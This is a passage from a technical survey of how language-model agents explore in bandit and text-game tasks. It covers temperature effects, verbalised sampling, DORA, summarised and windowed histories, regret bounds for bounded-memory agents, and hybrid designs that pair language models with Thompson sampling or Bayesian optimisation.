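| Agent | Runs without the best arm in the second half | Rounds on the best arm | Regret |
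|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 0% | 70% | 37.2 |
| DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |
| Greedy | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

At temperature 0, the regret matches that of choosing one arm at the start of each run and keeping it, with the best arm chosen in 2 of 20 runs. At 1.5, the model found the best arm and used it in two thirds of rounds, far above the 20% expected from random choice. Its scores must therefore have reflected the evidence even at temperature 0, but the distribution was too sharp for the model to act on it. This is the most encouraging result for the sharpening account, though it doesn't show that tuning caused the sharpening. In Wang and colleagues' two-armed experiments, however, the models'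 choices mostly stayed rigid at higher temperatures.

The benefit disappeared when actions were longer. In TextWorld, a set of text games where the agent types commands, the same Llama model scored 39% at temperature 0, 14% at temperature 1 and 0% at 1.5. Gurjar and colleagues attribute the decline to invalid and incoherent commands.

### Asking for a distribution in words

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalised sampling, which prompts the model for several responses together with their probabilities. A tuned model may still give its single most likely reply, but that reply describes a distribution. If the reply is "arm 1: 0.9, arm 2: 0.1", a program can choose arm 2 in 10% of draws, even if the model gives nearly the same reply every time.

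On the poems, this kept diversity at about 30% after DPO, which is two thirds of the base model's level. With ordinary prompts, diversity was 10.8%. Across creative-writing tasks it raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and larger models gained more. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus, with a divergence of 0.12.

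A bandit agent must update its probabilities correctly after each reward, and corpus frequencies can at best supply the prior. In the 2024 bandit experiments, GPT-4's stated probabilities were not updated correctly after rewards. Verbalised sampling fixes how a model samples from its probabilities but doesn't change how it updates them.

### DORA Explorer

DORA chooses among whole actions. When it explores, it works as follows:

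1. The model lists up to 20 candidate actions in one reply, and DORA removes those already tried in the same situation.
2. Each candidate gets a score $s=0.8\,\tilde\mu-0.2\,\tilde\sigma^2$, where $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of its tokens' log-probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates.
3. DORA draws a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$. A small $\lambda$ means nearly uniform choice, and a large one means nearly always taking the top score.

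In bandits, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule. In text games, the model chooses at each step whether to explore and what $\lambda$ to use.

Sharpening has little effect on DORA because of the rescaling. Cubing the odds triples differences in log-probability, and the rescaling divides out the factor of three. But it also removes information about the model's confidence. With two one-token candidates, the scores depend only on which is likelier, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same scores as 0.999 and 0.001. How much DORA explores in a bandit therefore depends on the round number and hardly at all on the evidence, which is the reverse of posterior sampling.

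DORA still works fairly well. Its regret was lower than Thompson sampling's after 200 rounds (15.3 against 17.6) but higher after 500. Between those two horizons, DORA's regret grew by a factor of 1.88 and Thompson sampling's by 1.46, compared with 1.58 for a square-root rate. With only 20 runs at each horizon, this is weak evidence about the long run.

In TextWorld, DORA raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 29% with a plain prompt to 45%. Picking uniformly from the same kind of candidate list gave only 15%, so variety alone was harmful and much of DORA's gain came from how it scored the candidates. Gurjar and colleagues note that the method needs token probabilities, which most commercial models don't expose.

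### Noise in tokens and noise in hypotheses

As in the corridor example, even a perfect distribution over single actions isn't posterior sampling when a plan takes several steps. Suppose an agent assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that a key is in the cellar, which takes five specific commands to reach. A posterior sampler goes there in one episode out of ten, but an agent that draws each command separately, with a 10% chance of the right one, gets there in one out of 100,000. A temperature that raises this chance to 30% per command improves the odds to about one in 400, but makes everything else the agent does noisier. DORA has the same limitation because it makes a new draw at every step.

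Adding a little random noise to a model's weights can change which token is most likely, which temperature never does. The same noise can last for a whole episode, so the model acts consistently until the next draw. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used this during training, drawing weights from an approximate posterior that their optimiser learns. Compared with plain GRPO, splitting each group of 16 answers among four draws raised the average mathematics score by 1.1 points for one model and 1.5 for the other. But this posterior describes uncertainty about the weights given the training data. It doesn't narrow when an agent that is no longer being trained collects rewards in a new task, so the agent would keep exploring as much after the answer was clear.

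A hypothesis can also persist as text. If the model writes "the key is in the cellar" at the start of an episode, that sentence stays in the context and makes each of the five commands more likely. Randomness is then needed only once, when the model or an outside program picks the sentence. The sentence must be picked with the right probability, and the model must then act on it, which Gemma 2 often failed to do even when its written reasoning was correct.

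## Limited context windows and summarised histories

A long enough run exceeds any finite context window. The software around the model must then drop old events or replace them with a summary, so the agent no longer conditions on the full history that the classical proofs require.

### When a summary loses nothing

Let $\phi(D)$ be the summary of a history $D$. It costs a posterior sampler nothing if it is a sufficient statistic, which means that for every task $M$ and every history $D$

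$$P(M\mid\phi(D))=P(M\mid D).$$

The sampler then picks each action with the same probability as before, so its regret bound doesn't change. An agent that discards the history as it goes must also be able to compute the next summary from the current one and the newest event.

For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, the numbers of pulls and successes meet both conditions. The bandit prompt of Gurjar and colleagues lists how often the agent has pressed each button and the button's average reward, and multiplying the two gives the number of successes. The average alone would not be enough, because an arm that has never succeeded has an average of 0 after one failure and after 20, and the sentence "this arm has never succeeded" is true in both cases. If that arm has a uniform prior over its success rate and the alternative is an arm known to succeed half the time, Thompson sampling picks the first arm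 with probability 25% after one failure, but about one in two million after 20.

Which summary is sufficient depends on the prior. If the rewards are Gaussian with unknown variance, the summary must include the sum of squared rewards as well as the counts and totals. If the arms drift over time, counts and totals are not enough because they omit when each reward came.

A prose summary of the history in a text environment generally isn't sufficient. Suppose an agent in a text game condenses a hundred commands into "searched the kitchen, found nothing useful" and leaves out a locked drawer. When it later finds a small key, it no longer knows where to try it. A single pair of histories with the same summary but different best actions shows that the summary omits relevant information. No test can rule out such a pair, because it would have to cover every possible history and use the model's task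 prior, which nobody knows. One can compare the agent's action probabilities at the same point with the full record and with the summary, but agreement shows only that the model didn't use the missing details at that point.

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su et al., 2024) uses a weaker standard. It calls a text version of the history sufficient if the best policy that reads it has the same long-run average regret per round as the best policy that reads the raw history. A summary can pass this test while raising total regret from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{0.9}$, since the average goes to zero in both cases. The definition also covers only the best possible policy, so an actual language model may still use a sufficient summary poorly.

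### What a sliding window costs

The simplest way to shorten a history is to keep only its most recent part. Suppose that the average rewards of two arms differ by $\Delta=0.1$, that single rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.3$, and that a Thompson sampler with a flat prior remembers $n=25$ rewards from each arm. Treat these as a fresh sample in every round. The sampler draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution around the remembered average, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}=0.06$. The remembered average itself deviates from the true one with the same standard deviation. The difference between the two sampled values therefore has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}=0.12$, and the sampler picks the worse arm with probability

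$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\Big)=\Phi(-0.83)\approx0.20,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

This probability never falls, because $n$ never grows. The agent loses 0.02 per round, which adds up to 20 in 1,000 rounds and 2,000 in 100,000. With the full history, the leading term of the regret is $2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta$, or about 12 after 1,000 rounds and 21 after 100,000. The difference is still small after 1,000 rounds, so an experiment of that length would hardly reveal the problem.

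A window of the last 50 rounds does slightly worse, since it holds fewer rewards from the arm that the agent seldom pulls. By the same approximation, the agent picks the worse arm about 24% of the time. Lengthening the window reduces this error rate quickly if the gap between the arms is large, and with 400 rewards from each arm it falls to 0.04%. But halving the gap quadruples the memory required for the same error rate, whereas two running totals per arm take up almost no space and include every reward.

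Forgetting can help an agent that explores too little. A greedy algorithm that tries any arm missing from its record can still abandon the best arm permanently if it keeps its full history. If it keeps only the last 50 rounds, it retries each arm that drops out of that window, including the best one. It also keeps retrying the bad arms, so its regret is still linear.

### Regret theory for agents with bounded memory

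Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, prove a regret bound for an agent that compresses its history into one of $S$ states, using a rule $\phi$ fixed in advance. For each state and action, the agent keeps a count and an optimistic estimate of future reward, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. They measure the lost information by the distortion

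$$\delta_\tau=\max_{s,a}\Big(\sup_{D:\,\phi(D)=s}Q^*_\tau(D,a)-\inf_{D:\,\phi(D)=s}Q^*_\tau(D,a)\Big).$$

Here $Q^*_\tau(D,a)$ is the best achievable future reward after history $D$ and action $a$, discounted so that the agent plans about $\tau$ steps ahead. The distortion is the largest difference in value between two histories that the agent can't tell apart.

Let $\tilde\tau$ be roughly the time it takes to assess the best policy that uses only the state, and $\bar\delta$ the largest distortion over planning horizons of at least $\tilde\tau$. With $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

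$$\tilde O\big((\sqrt{SA}+\tilde\tau)\,T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tilde\tau^5\big)+4\bar\delta\,T.$$

So the bound includes a term of up to four times the distortion at every step. Dong and colleagues also show that in some environments every policy restricted to the state loses at least $\bar\delta$ per step, so no algorithm using only that state can remove the linear term in general. Without distortion, the bound grows like $T^{4/5}$, which is sublinear but worse than $\sqrt{T}$. Its constants are so large that, for a two-armed bandit, it falls below the trivial limit of 1 per step only after about $7\times10^{15}$ steps.

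The linear term can be far too pessimistic. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step. Slow service is free but can cause a delay, after which few customers arrive until the agent has served a dozen without another delay. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present. By a rough calculation, a recent delay lowers future profit by about $50, which makes the linear term about $200 per step, although no policy averages more than $0.50. The missing information has no value here because the best policy is always to choose fast service. The simulated agent learned to do better than constant slow service.

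Distortion covers only what the agent forgets about its current situation. The agent keeps its knowledge of how the environment works separately, in the table of estimates. In a bandit, the value of an arm doesn't depend on the history, so the distortion is zero even with a single state. The theorem's bound therefore has no linear term for a bandit, although the Thompson sampler with a window has linear regret. A prompted agent has to keep both kinds of information in its context, so the theorem doesn't apply to it unless an outside program maintains the table.

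Dong and colleagues' agent discards what it has learned at steps 20, 40, 80 and so on. Without distortion, its regret is still sublinear because each period between resets is twice as long as the one before. A context window leads to linear regret because its length is fixed.

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, deal with forgotten knowledge by extending the information ratio. Let $P_t$ be what the agent retains about the environment $M$ in round $t$, and $\chi$ what it is trying to learn, such as which arm is best. The mutual information $I(\chi;M\mid P_t)$ is then what the agent still has to learn about $\chi$. With $r_t$ the expected loss in round $t$ and $\varepsilon_t\ge0$ any tolerated loss, the simplest version of their ratio is

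$$\Gamma_t=\frac{\max(r_t-\varepsilon_t,\,0)^2}{I(\chi;M\mid P_t)-I(\chi;M\mid P_{t+1})},$$

and the Bayesian regret is at most

$$\sqrt{I(\chi;M)\sum_t\Gamma_t}+\sum_t\varepsilon_t.$$

The denominator includes only information that the agent *retains*. The theorem also requires that $I(\chi;M\mid P_t)$ never increase, so the agent must have no net loss of information about its target.

In the sliding-window example, suppose each arm is equally likely to be the better one. Once the window is full, the agent forgets as much as it learns, so the denominator is zero while the expected loss stays at 0.02. The ratio is infinite unless $\varepsilon_t$ is at least 0.02, and an $\varepsilon_t$ of that size adds $0.02\,T$ to the bound, the same linear loss as before.

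An agent with little memory can also aim for a near-optimal arm instead of the best one. With 1,000 arms, identifying the best one takes up to 10 bits. If the arms are statistically alike and a tenth of them are within $\varepsilon$ of the best, identifying the first of those takes at most 4.8 bits on average. Settling for that arm can add as much as $\varepsilon T$ to the agent's regret.

### Experiments with raw and summarised histories

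Only one prompt worked for GPT-4 in the 2024 bandit experiments, and it failed when a raw list of outcomes replaced the counts and averages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that a model given a raw list may make arithmetic errors when summarising it, or may not summarise it at all. Counts also remove the effect of order, because the same outcomes produce the same prompt in any order. An agent given only counts and totals therefore automatically passes the invariance test for posterior samplers.

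Nie and colleagues compared the two formats on 16 bandit problems with up to 20 arms, using models from 2024. Their win rate is the percentage of comparisons with other agents in which an agent earned significantly more reward:

| History in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Counts and averages | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |

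The summary helped three of the four models, but UCB had a win rate of 90.6. A sufficient summary evidently doesn't make a model explore. On bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash with the summary picked the best arm in 9.3% of the first 100 rounds and 10.7% of the first 1,000. For UCB, this share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%. The Llama model of Gurjar and colleagues also received counts and averages, and it usually abandoned the best arm at temperature 0.

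Fine-tuning reversed the result. When Nie and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate UCB, its win rate was 65.6 with raw histories and 28.3 with summaries. (Their text describes these summaries as counts and averages, but their table describes them as the two parts of each arm's UCB score.) They attribute the difference to the richer information in the raw list. But either kind of summary contains everything needed to work out UCB's choice, so that can't be the whole explanation, and the model must have learned to use the summary less well.

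Short summaries are also hard to find outside simple bandits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that with many arms or many contexts, each combination comes up only a few times, so averages barely shorten the record. In one task from Nie and colleagues, the agent recommends one of 30 films to users described by a text profile and five numbers. If ratings are linear in those five numbers, with separate weights for each film, a sufficient statistic takes 20 numbers per film, or 600 numbers to summarise only 200 rounds. Nie and colleagues expected language models to find such statistics hard to interpret and didn't test them. With raw histories, Flash won none of its comparisons on the film tasks and Pro won 7.1%.

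### Long contexts and compressed memory

A larger context window helps only if the model uses what is in it. In the earlier example of two arms with a gap of 0.1, if the prompt lists 400 rewards from each arm, an exact Thompson sampler picks the worse arm in 0.04% of rounds. A model that in effect uses only 25 rewards from each arm picks it in 20% of rounds, the same as if the prompt had left out the rest.

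Summarising the full record as counts and averages would lower the weaker model's share of wrong picks to 0.04% and leave the exact sampler's unchanged at 0.04%. Summarising only the last 25 rewards from each arm would not help the weaker model, and it would raise the exact sampler's share to 20%. A summary can help a model that updates badly because it does part of the updating in advance. But it can never contain more information about the task than the history it came from, so an agent that already makes the best use of its history can't gain from one.

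Finding one fact in a long text is weak evidence that a model can act as a bandit agent, which has to combine hundreds of rewards. Nie and colleagues tested models on bandit decisions after adding five complete runs of UCB to the prompt as examples, which in the film task meant another 1,000 rounds of text. In the version that also supplied UCB's scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate fell from 64.3 to 25.0, while Flash's rose from 46.4 to 60.7. They note that models can use information less effectively in longer contexts, but they suspect that the examples disrupted Pro's reasoning. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and newer models may behave differently.

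Software for long-running agents often has the model summarise its history when the context is nearly full and continue from the summary. RAFA's memory buffer is safer in this respect because it keeps the full history alongside its verbal summaries, at least until the buffer outgrows the context.

When the model writes the summary and the software deletes the original history, any error in the model's updating becomes permanent. If the model writes "arm 2 is bad" after a single failure, later calls can't recover how weak the evidence was, and an agent that avoids arm 2 never collects more. Losses also accumulate with each rewrite. If a given fact has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20. A program that keeps running counts outside the context avoids both problems, but someone has to decide in advance what it should count.

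## Agents that combine a language model with an explicit learning algorithm

A program that keeps exact counts can also compute a posterior from them, sample from it and choose the action. In such a hybrid agent, a regret proof has to assume that the language model is right only about the part it supplies. Hybrid designs differ in what that part is:

| The language model supplies | The algorithm does | Remaining assumption |
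|---|---|---|
| A prior for each arm | Updating, sampling and choosing | The prior and the form of the rewards are right |
| Each step of posterior sampling, in separate calls | Putting the steps in order | Every call does its step accurately |
| Predictions of unseen outcomes | Averaging the completed record and choosing | The predictions are accurate, and the order of an arm's outcomes carries no information |
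| Relations between arms, or code for a statistical model | Updating, sampling and choosing | The relations or the model are right |

### Priors written by a language model

Before the first round, a designer can have the language model estimate each arm's average reward. Suppose the arms are news articles, and the model estimates that 30% of readers will click on one of them, with confidence equivalent to having observed 10 readers. The program then starts that article's record with 3 clicks and 7 non-clicks, and ordinary Thompson sampling adds the real ones. *Structure, Not Belief* (Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala, 2026) cites *Jump starting bandits with LLM-generated prior knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) as an example of supplying a prior over the arms' average rewards, along with later work by Bayley, Wilson and colleagues (2025) on how such bandits handle noisy priors. *When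 Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes another variant, in which the agent relies on the language model's guidance at first and gradually switches to a standard bandit algorithm.

The program updates exactly, samples correctly and keeps all the data, so the main risk is a wrong prior. The model's stated confidence can matter more than its estimate. Suppose the model underrates an article that 60% of readers would click on, and the alternative is known to get clicks from 50%. With a prior worth 10 readers, Thompson sampling tries the underrated article in 9% of rounds until it has some data on it. With the same estimate and a prior worth 100 readers, it would try the article in about one round in 43,000.

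A weak prior is safer, but real data soon outweigh it. On a news task with 200 articles, Kakaria and colleagues found that adding made-up observations based on a language model's answers left regret 1.1% higher than using no prior. The same approach also has trouble outside bandits. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), on tuning software settings, notes that starting points from a single pass of a language model are often unreliable when the settings interact in complex ways.

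### Posterior sampling in separate calls

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, have the language model carry out every step of posterior sampling, but in separate calls:

1. One call reads a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and writes a single hypothesis about the environment.
2. Another call receives this hypothesis and chooses each action in the episode as if it were true.
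3. After the episode, a further call revises the text in light of what happened.

The designer writes the first version of the text, which serves as the prior. In Wordle, for example, the hypothesis is a possible target word. The hypothesis stays fixed for a whole episode, as posterior sampling requires. But no regret theorem covers this agent, because any of the calls can be inaccurate and the text is its only memory between episodes.

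The sampling call was inaccurate even in a simple test, the five-armed bandit of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. GPT-4o kept the counts correctly and chose the best arm under each sampled hypothesis. But at temperature 1, the sampled hypothesis in many runs favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent acted greedily. At temperature 1.2, the agent had lower regret than classical Thompson sampling over 100 rounds, but Arumugam and Griffiths don't claim that it is better because they did only 20 runs.

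The posterior-sampling agent had lower regret than Reflexion and two other language-model agents in two puzzles, although no prompt told it to explore. One puzzle was a lock with 720 possible three-digit codes and eight attempts, and the other was Wordle with six attempts. Both gave feedback on every digit or letter. Even when the comparison agents used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they weren't significantly better than the posterior-sampling agent with GPT-4o. These puzzles don't test whether the sampling probabilities are right. Feedback rules out every wrong code the agent tries, so an agent that always tried the first code still possible would also keep exploring.

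RiverSwim, a chain of states with a current, is harder because its transitions are random. Arumugam and Griffiths shortened it to three states. Regret was nearly linear with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, it was sublinear and about as low as that of classical posterior sampling. Adding a fourth state and longer episodes made regret linear again. The hypotheses still gave probability to transitions that never occur, and the model often chose badly even when the hypothesis was accurate. In the GPT-4o runs, the updating call occasionally dropped a transition from the text, which could stop the agent from ever reaching the large reward. Separating the steps exposed these failures of updating and planning but didn't remove them. Newer models may fail less often, but the experiments don't show how long a chain they could handle.

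In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem and gave each a probability. This list was the agent's prior, and it sometimes omitted the true solution. The agent had 20 rounds to ask questions or propose solutions. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true solution, with a probability chosen by GPT-4o, the agent did far better than the other agents. A real designer can't make this correction, because it requires knowing the solution.

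Posterior sampling never pulls a purely informative arm, so Arumugam and Griffiths also built an agent that prompts the language model to estimate each action's expected loss and information gain. A program then chooses the action probabilities that minimise the information ratio. In ten trials of a bandit with one informative arm and ten ordinary ones, this agent pulled the informative arm first and the best arm from then on.

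Designers can also have the model carry out a known algorithm itself, by explaining UCB in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on UCB's choices. The earlier experiments with these two approaches produced arithmetic errors and a learned formula that never returns to a neglected arm. Arumugam and Griffiths add that a model trained to imitate a classical algorithm is limited to the kinds of problem that algorithm can handle. For example, UCB cannot generate training examples from open-ended customer complaints.

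### Generating the missing outcomes

It was unclear how RAFA, the planning agent described earlier, could get a sampled environment from a model that predicts the next outcome. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) obtain one by having the model predict a whole sequence of future outcomes. For the arm that has a 0.4 probability of always paying 0.9 and a 0.6 probability of always paying 0.1, an exact predictor generates a first payment of 0.9 in 40% of cases. Once that payment is in the context, the model predicts 0.9 with certainty in every later round. The generated payments therefore average 0.9 with probability 0.4, exactly as in a posterior sample. If an arm instead pays 1 or 0 at random in every round, the generated payments average about 0.5, so the noise that misled an agent comparing single draws cancels out.

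The agent follows these steps in each round:

1. Set up a table with one row per arm and one column per round, and enter the outcomes seen so far.
2. Generate the missing entries of each row one at a time, conditioning each on the real and generated entries already in that row.
3. Pick the arm whose completed row has the highest average reward.
4. Enter the real outcome and discard the generated ones.

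If the predictions are exact, the completed table has the same distribution as the true one given the history. The agent therefore picks each arm with the posterior probability that it is best, without anyone specifying a prior or a likelihood. Agents that take shortcuts in generating the rewards lose this property. In a test by Cai and colleagues, an agent that generated only one reward per arm kept exploring at random and had linear regret. Another averaged many independently drawn rewards, which made it greedy.

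The model trains on complete sequences of outcomes, read from left to right, but the agent sees an arm's outcomes only in the rounds when it pulls that arm, say rounds 3, 17 and 40. To handle this difference, Cai and colleagues assume that the arms are independent of each other and that each arm's outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The outcomes of rounds 3, 17 and 40 then have the same joint distribution as those of rounds 1, 2 and 3, so a model that predicts recorded sequences accurately also predicts the agent's partial ones accurately. Only the real outcomes have to be exchangeable. The model's predictions may depend on order, and the resulting errors raise its prediction loss.

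### Regret in terms of prediction loss

Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's excess loss, which is the expected log loss over one arm's $T$ outcomes minus that of a perfect predictor. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues prove a bound that, summed over $T$ rounds, is

$$\mathrm{BReg}(T)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12|\mathcal{A}|\,T\ln|\mathcal{A}|}+T\sqrt{\tfrac12|\mathcal{A}|\,\varepsilon}.$$

The proof treats the sequence model as a simulator. In a simulated world where the model's predictions are exactly right, the agent is an exact Thompson sampler, and the information-ratio theorem gives the term of order $\sqrt{T}$. When the same agent runs in the real world, the divergence between the real and simulated histories is at most $|\mathcal{A}|\varepsilon$, because that is the total prediction error over the whole table and the agent reveals only part of it. Pinsker's inequality converts this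 bound into one on the difference in average regret, which gives the other term.

This bound has no distribution ratio, unlike the one for imitating Thompson sampling. The agent's choices determine which entries of the table it sees but don't change the entries themselves. A mistaken belief therefore can't lead the agent to histories whose expected prediction error exceeds the total for the table. In an MDP, an action changes what happens later, so this argument doesn't apply.

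The penalty for prediction error is still severe. With five arms and 500 rounds, the square-root term is 45, and the penalty reaches the same size when $\varepsilon$ is 0.0032 nats. Since $\varepsilon$ is a total over 500 predictions, this is an average excess of only about six millionths of a nat per prediction. An excess of 0.002 bits per prediction, about the error of Qwen2.5-7B's averaged predictions on long runs of coin flips, would make the bound exceed the maximum loss of 1 per round.

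If the model has the wrong prior but is otherwise exact, its predictions improve as outcomes arrive, so $\varepsilon$ is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true prior to the model's, for any $T$. The penalty then grows linearly with $T$, and Cai and colleagues give an example in which a constant loss per round occurs. The divergence is infinite if the model's prior rules out something that can happen, so the bound doesn't limit $\varepsilon$ in a case like the missing solution in the customer-service task.

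One can measure the model's log loss on held-out recordings without running an agent, which is a practical advantage over the earlier bounds. Comparing log losses shows which of two models has the smaller penalty, but not how large either penalty is, because the perfect predictor's loss is unknown outside simulations.

Good predictions can also rule out arms in advance. Cai and colleagues prove that if the prior information leaves $k$ arms with more than a $1/T$ chance of being best, regret is at most

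$$|\mathcal{A}|-k+\sqrt{\tfrac12k\,T\ln|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

For 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,800 if 20 articles remain plausible, compared with about 5,900 for the bound without screening.

In a simulation with ten arms and a known true prior, the method had nearly the same regret as exact Thompson sampling. Cai and colleagues then used recorded clicks on about 11,000 news articles. DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned for the task, processed the headlines, and another network combined its output with the click counts. This agent had the lowest regret, but Thompson sampling with a uniform prior that ignored headlines came close. On 2,280 new articles, the method's uncertainty intervals contained the true click rate about as often as they should. Intervals from an ensemble of 50 networks contained it far too rarely.

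These models were trained on past articles with complete sequences of outcomes, and a designer may not have such data for a new task. Cai and colleagues suggest prompting a general language model instead, but don't test this in an agent. It would be difficult, because their agent generated 500 outcomes per arm for every decision, and the prompted models that Falck and colleagues tested often strayed from Bayesian behaviour within 100 steps.

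### Structure without beliefs

A language model can also tell a program which arms are alike without estimating how good they are. In the setting of Kakaria and colleagues, the agent plays several arms per round and sees each one's reward. After 30 rounds of ordinary Thompson sampling, a language model sorts the arms into eight groups. The program ranks the groups by average reward so far and gives each arm its group's rank $f_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then draws the arms' sampled values with the correlations

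$$\Sigma_{ij}=0.7\,\exp\!\big(-(f_i-f_j)^2/(2\times0.5^2)\big)\qquad(i\neq j).$$

The agent keeps a separate posterior mean and variance for each arm and computes them only from real rewards. A bad grouping therefore doesn't change the agent's beliefs for any given record of rewards, which is why Kakaria and colleagues consider structure safer than a prior. But the grouping does affect which rewards the agent collects. If two arms had a correlation of 1 and equally wide posteriors, the arm with the higher mean would always have the higher sampled value, so the agent would be greedy between them.

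The regret theorem applies only to an idealised Gaussian version whose correlations match the true prior. For $d$ arms in $K$ groups, the bound improves by a factor of $\sqrt{d/K}$, but only as the correlation within groups approaches 1. At the values used in the experiments, the theoretical advantage disappears within 150 rounds.

Correlated sampling nevertheless cut regret by 19% over 2,500 rounds in synthetic problems and by 41% over 10,000 rounds on the news task with 200 articles. Kakaria and colleagues then replaced the language model with groupings of known quality in the synthetic problems:

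| Sampler | Reduction in regret against ordinary Thompson sampling |
|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 13.9% |
| Random grouping | 13.8% |
| Best arms grouped with the worst | 14.2% |
| No grouping, sampling noise multiplied by 0.6 | 27.1% |

So the language model's knowledge wasn't the source of the gain in these problems. To see what was, suppose every pair of arms has correlation $\rho$ and all posteriors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise in each arm's sampled value can then be written as

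$$\sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i\big),$$

where $z$ is common to all arms and $e_i$ is independent. The common part shifts every arm equally and can't change the ranking. With $\rho=0.7$, the agent therefore behaves like ordinary Thompson sampling with its noise multiplied by 0.55. Exploring less pays off in a short run, but after 25,000 rounds the agent with reduced noise was only 1% ahead. On the news task, the larger gain may come from real similarities between articles, but the main results include no random grouping to check this.

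In *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (Yu, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the language model supplies much more. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every input. The paper's system, HarBO, has a language model read background documents and earlier records, then write code for the Gaussian process's average and correlations and add data points from those records. A fixed program checks the code, computes the posterior and picks the next input, by default with a UCB rule. Because the average and the added data are beliefs about the function, HarBO lacks the protection of supplying only structure.

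Its regret bound per round contains the term

$$\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{\bar\kappa},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in a round and $\bar\kappa$ is the average divergence between the correct belief given all the documents and the belief that the code expresses. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows a loss of a tenth of $\Delta_{\max}$ in every round. Unlike a log loss, $\bar\kappa$ can't be measured on recordings, because nobody knows the correct belief given a pile of documents. Yu and colleagues point out that it can shrink to zero as data arrive, provided that the code describes the function's form correctly and the agent keeps collecting informative data. They also prove that adding more context doesn't always tighten the bound.

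In tests on synthetic functions, machine-learning model tuning, molecular docking and chemical reactions, HarBO was competitive with specialised methods that use language models. These results support HarBO as a convenient way to bring documents into a standard optimiser, but do not show a large gain.

### Reasoning models that write their own algorithm

Filbry and colleagues question whether such a strict division of labour is still necessary, because they found that models with reasoning and code tools can compute difficult posteriors accurately. Designers built harnesses for belief updating because they assumed that language models update badly. If a model can write and run the correct program, a fixed harness may only restrict it.

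This is a good argument against using a harness just to apply Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that the model will explore. Their tests fixed the prior from outside, and the task was to identify a hidden answer, so a more informative experiment was simply better. A bandit agent has to give up expected reward to get information, and an accurate posterior doesn't ensure that it will. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports that language models used as optimisers searched greedily around the best value found so far, and lists exploration forced by outside software as one possible remedy.

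A model could close this gap by writing a Thompson sampler and following its output in every round. The classical theorem would then cover the agent, if the program described the task correctly. Yu and colleagues tested a similar approach by letting general coding agents write their own optimisation programs. The programs worked well on the familiar problem of tuning machine-learning models, but were less effective on unfamiliar synthetic tasks where much of the useful information was in the context.

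### Choosing the hypotheses and the likelihood

An explicit algorithm considers only the possibilities it is given. For Wordle, the designers decided that the unknown was a target word, so the agent never had to track uncertainty about anything else. A customer's problem has no ready list of possible causes. An agent can avoid listing hypotheses by generating missing outcomes, but someone must still define the arms and decide that the order of outcomes doesn't matter.

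A wrong likelihood can lose a lot of reward even when every calculation is exact. Suppose an arm has succeeded in 800 of 1,000 pulls, its success rate then drops to 20%, and another arm is known to succeed half the time. A program that models the success rate as fixed needs about 1,000 more pulls before its estimate falls below 50%, and loses 300 in expected reward over those pulls. An agent that uses only the last 50 pulls needs about 25 and loses 7.5, but it would have linear regret in a stable environment.

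A designer who knows the domain can choose between these models. If the language model chooses, the regret bound again depends on its judgement. If it chooses a model that assumes fixed success rates and the rates are in fact drifting, the program cannot detect the drift, however much more data it collects.
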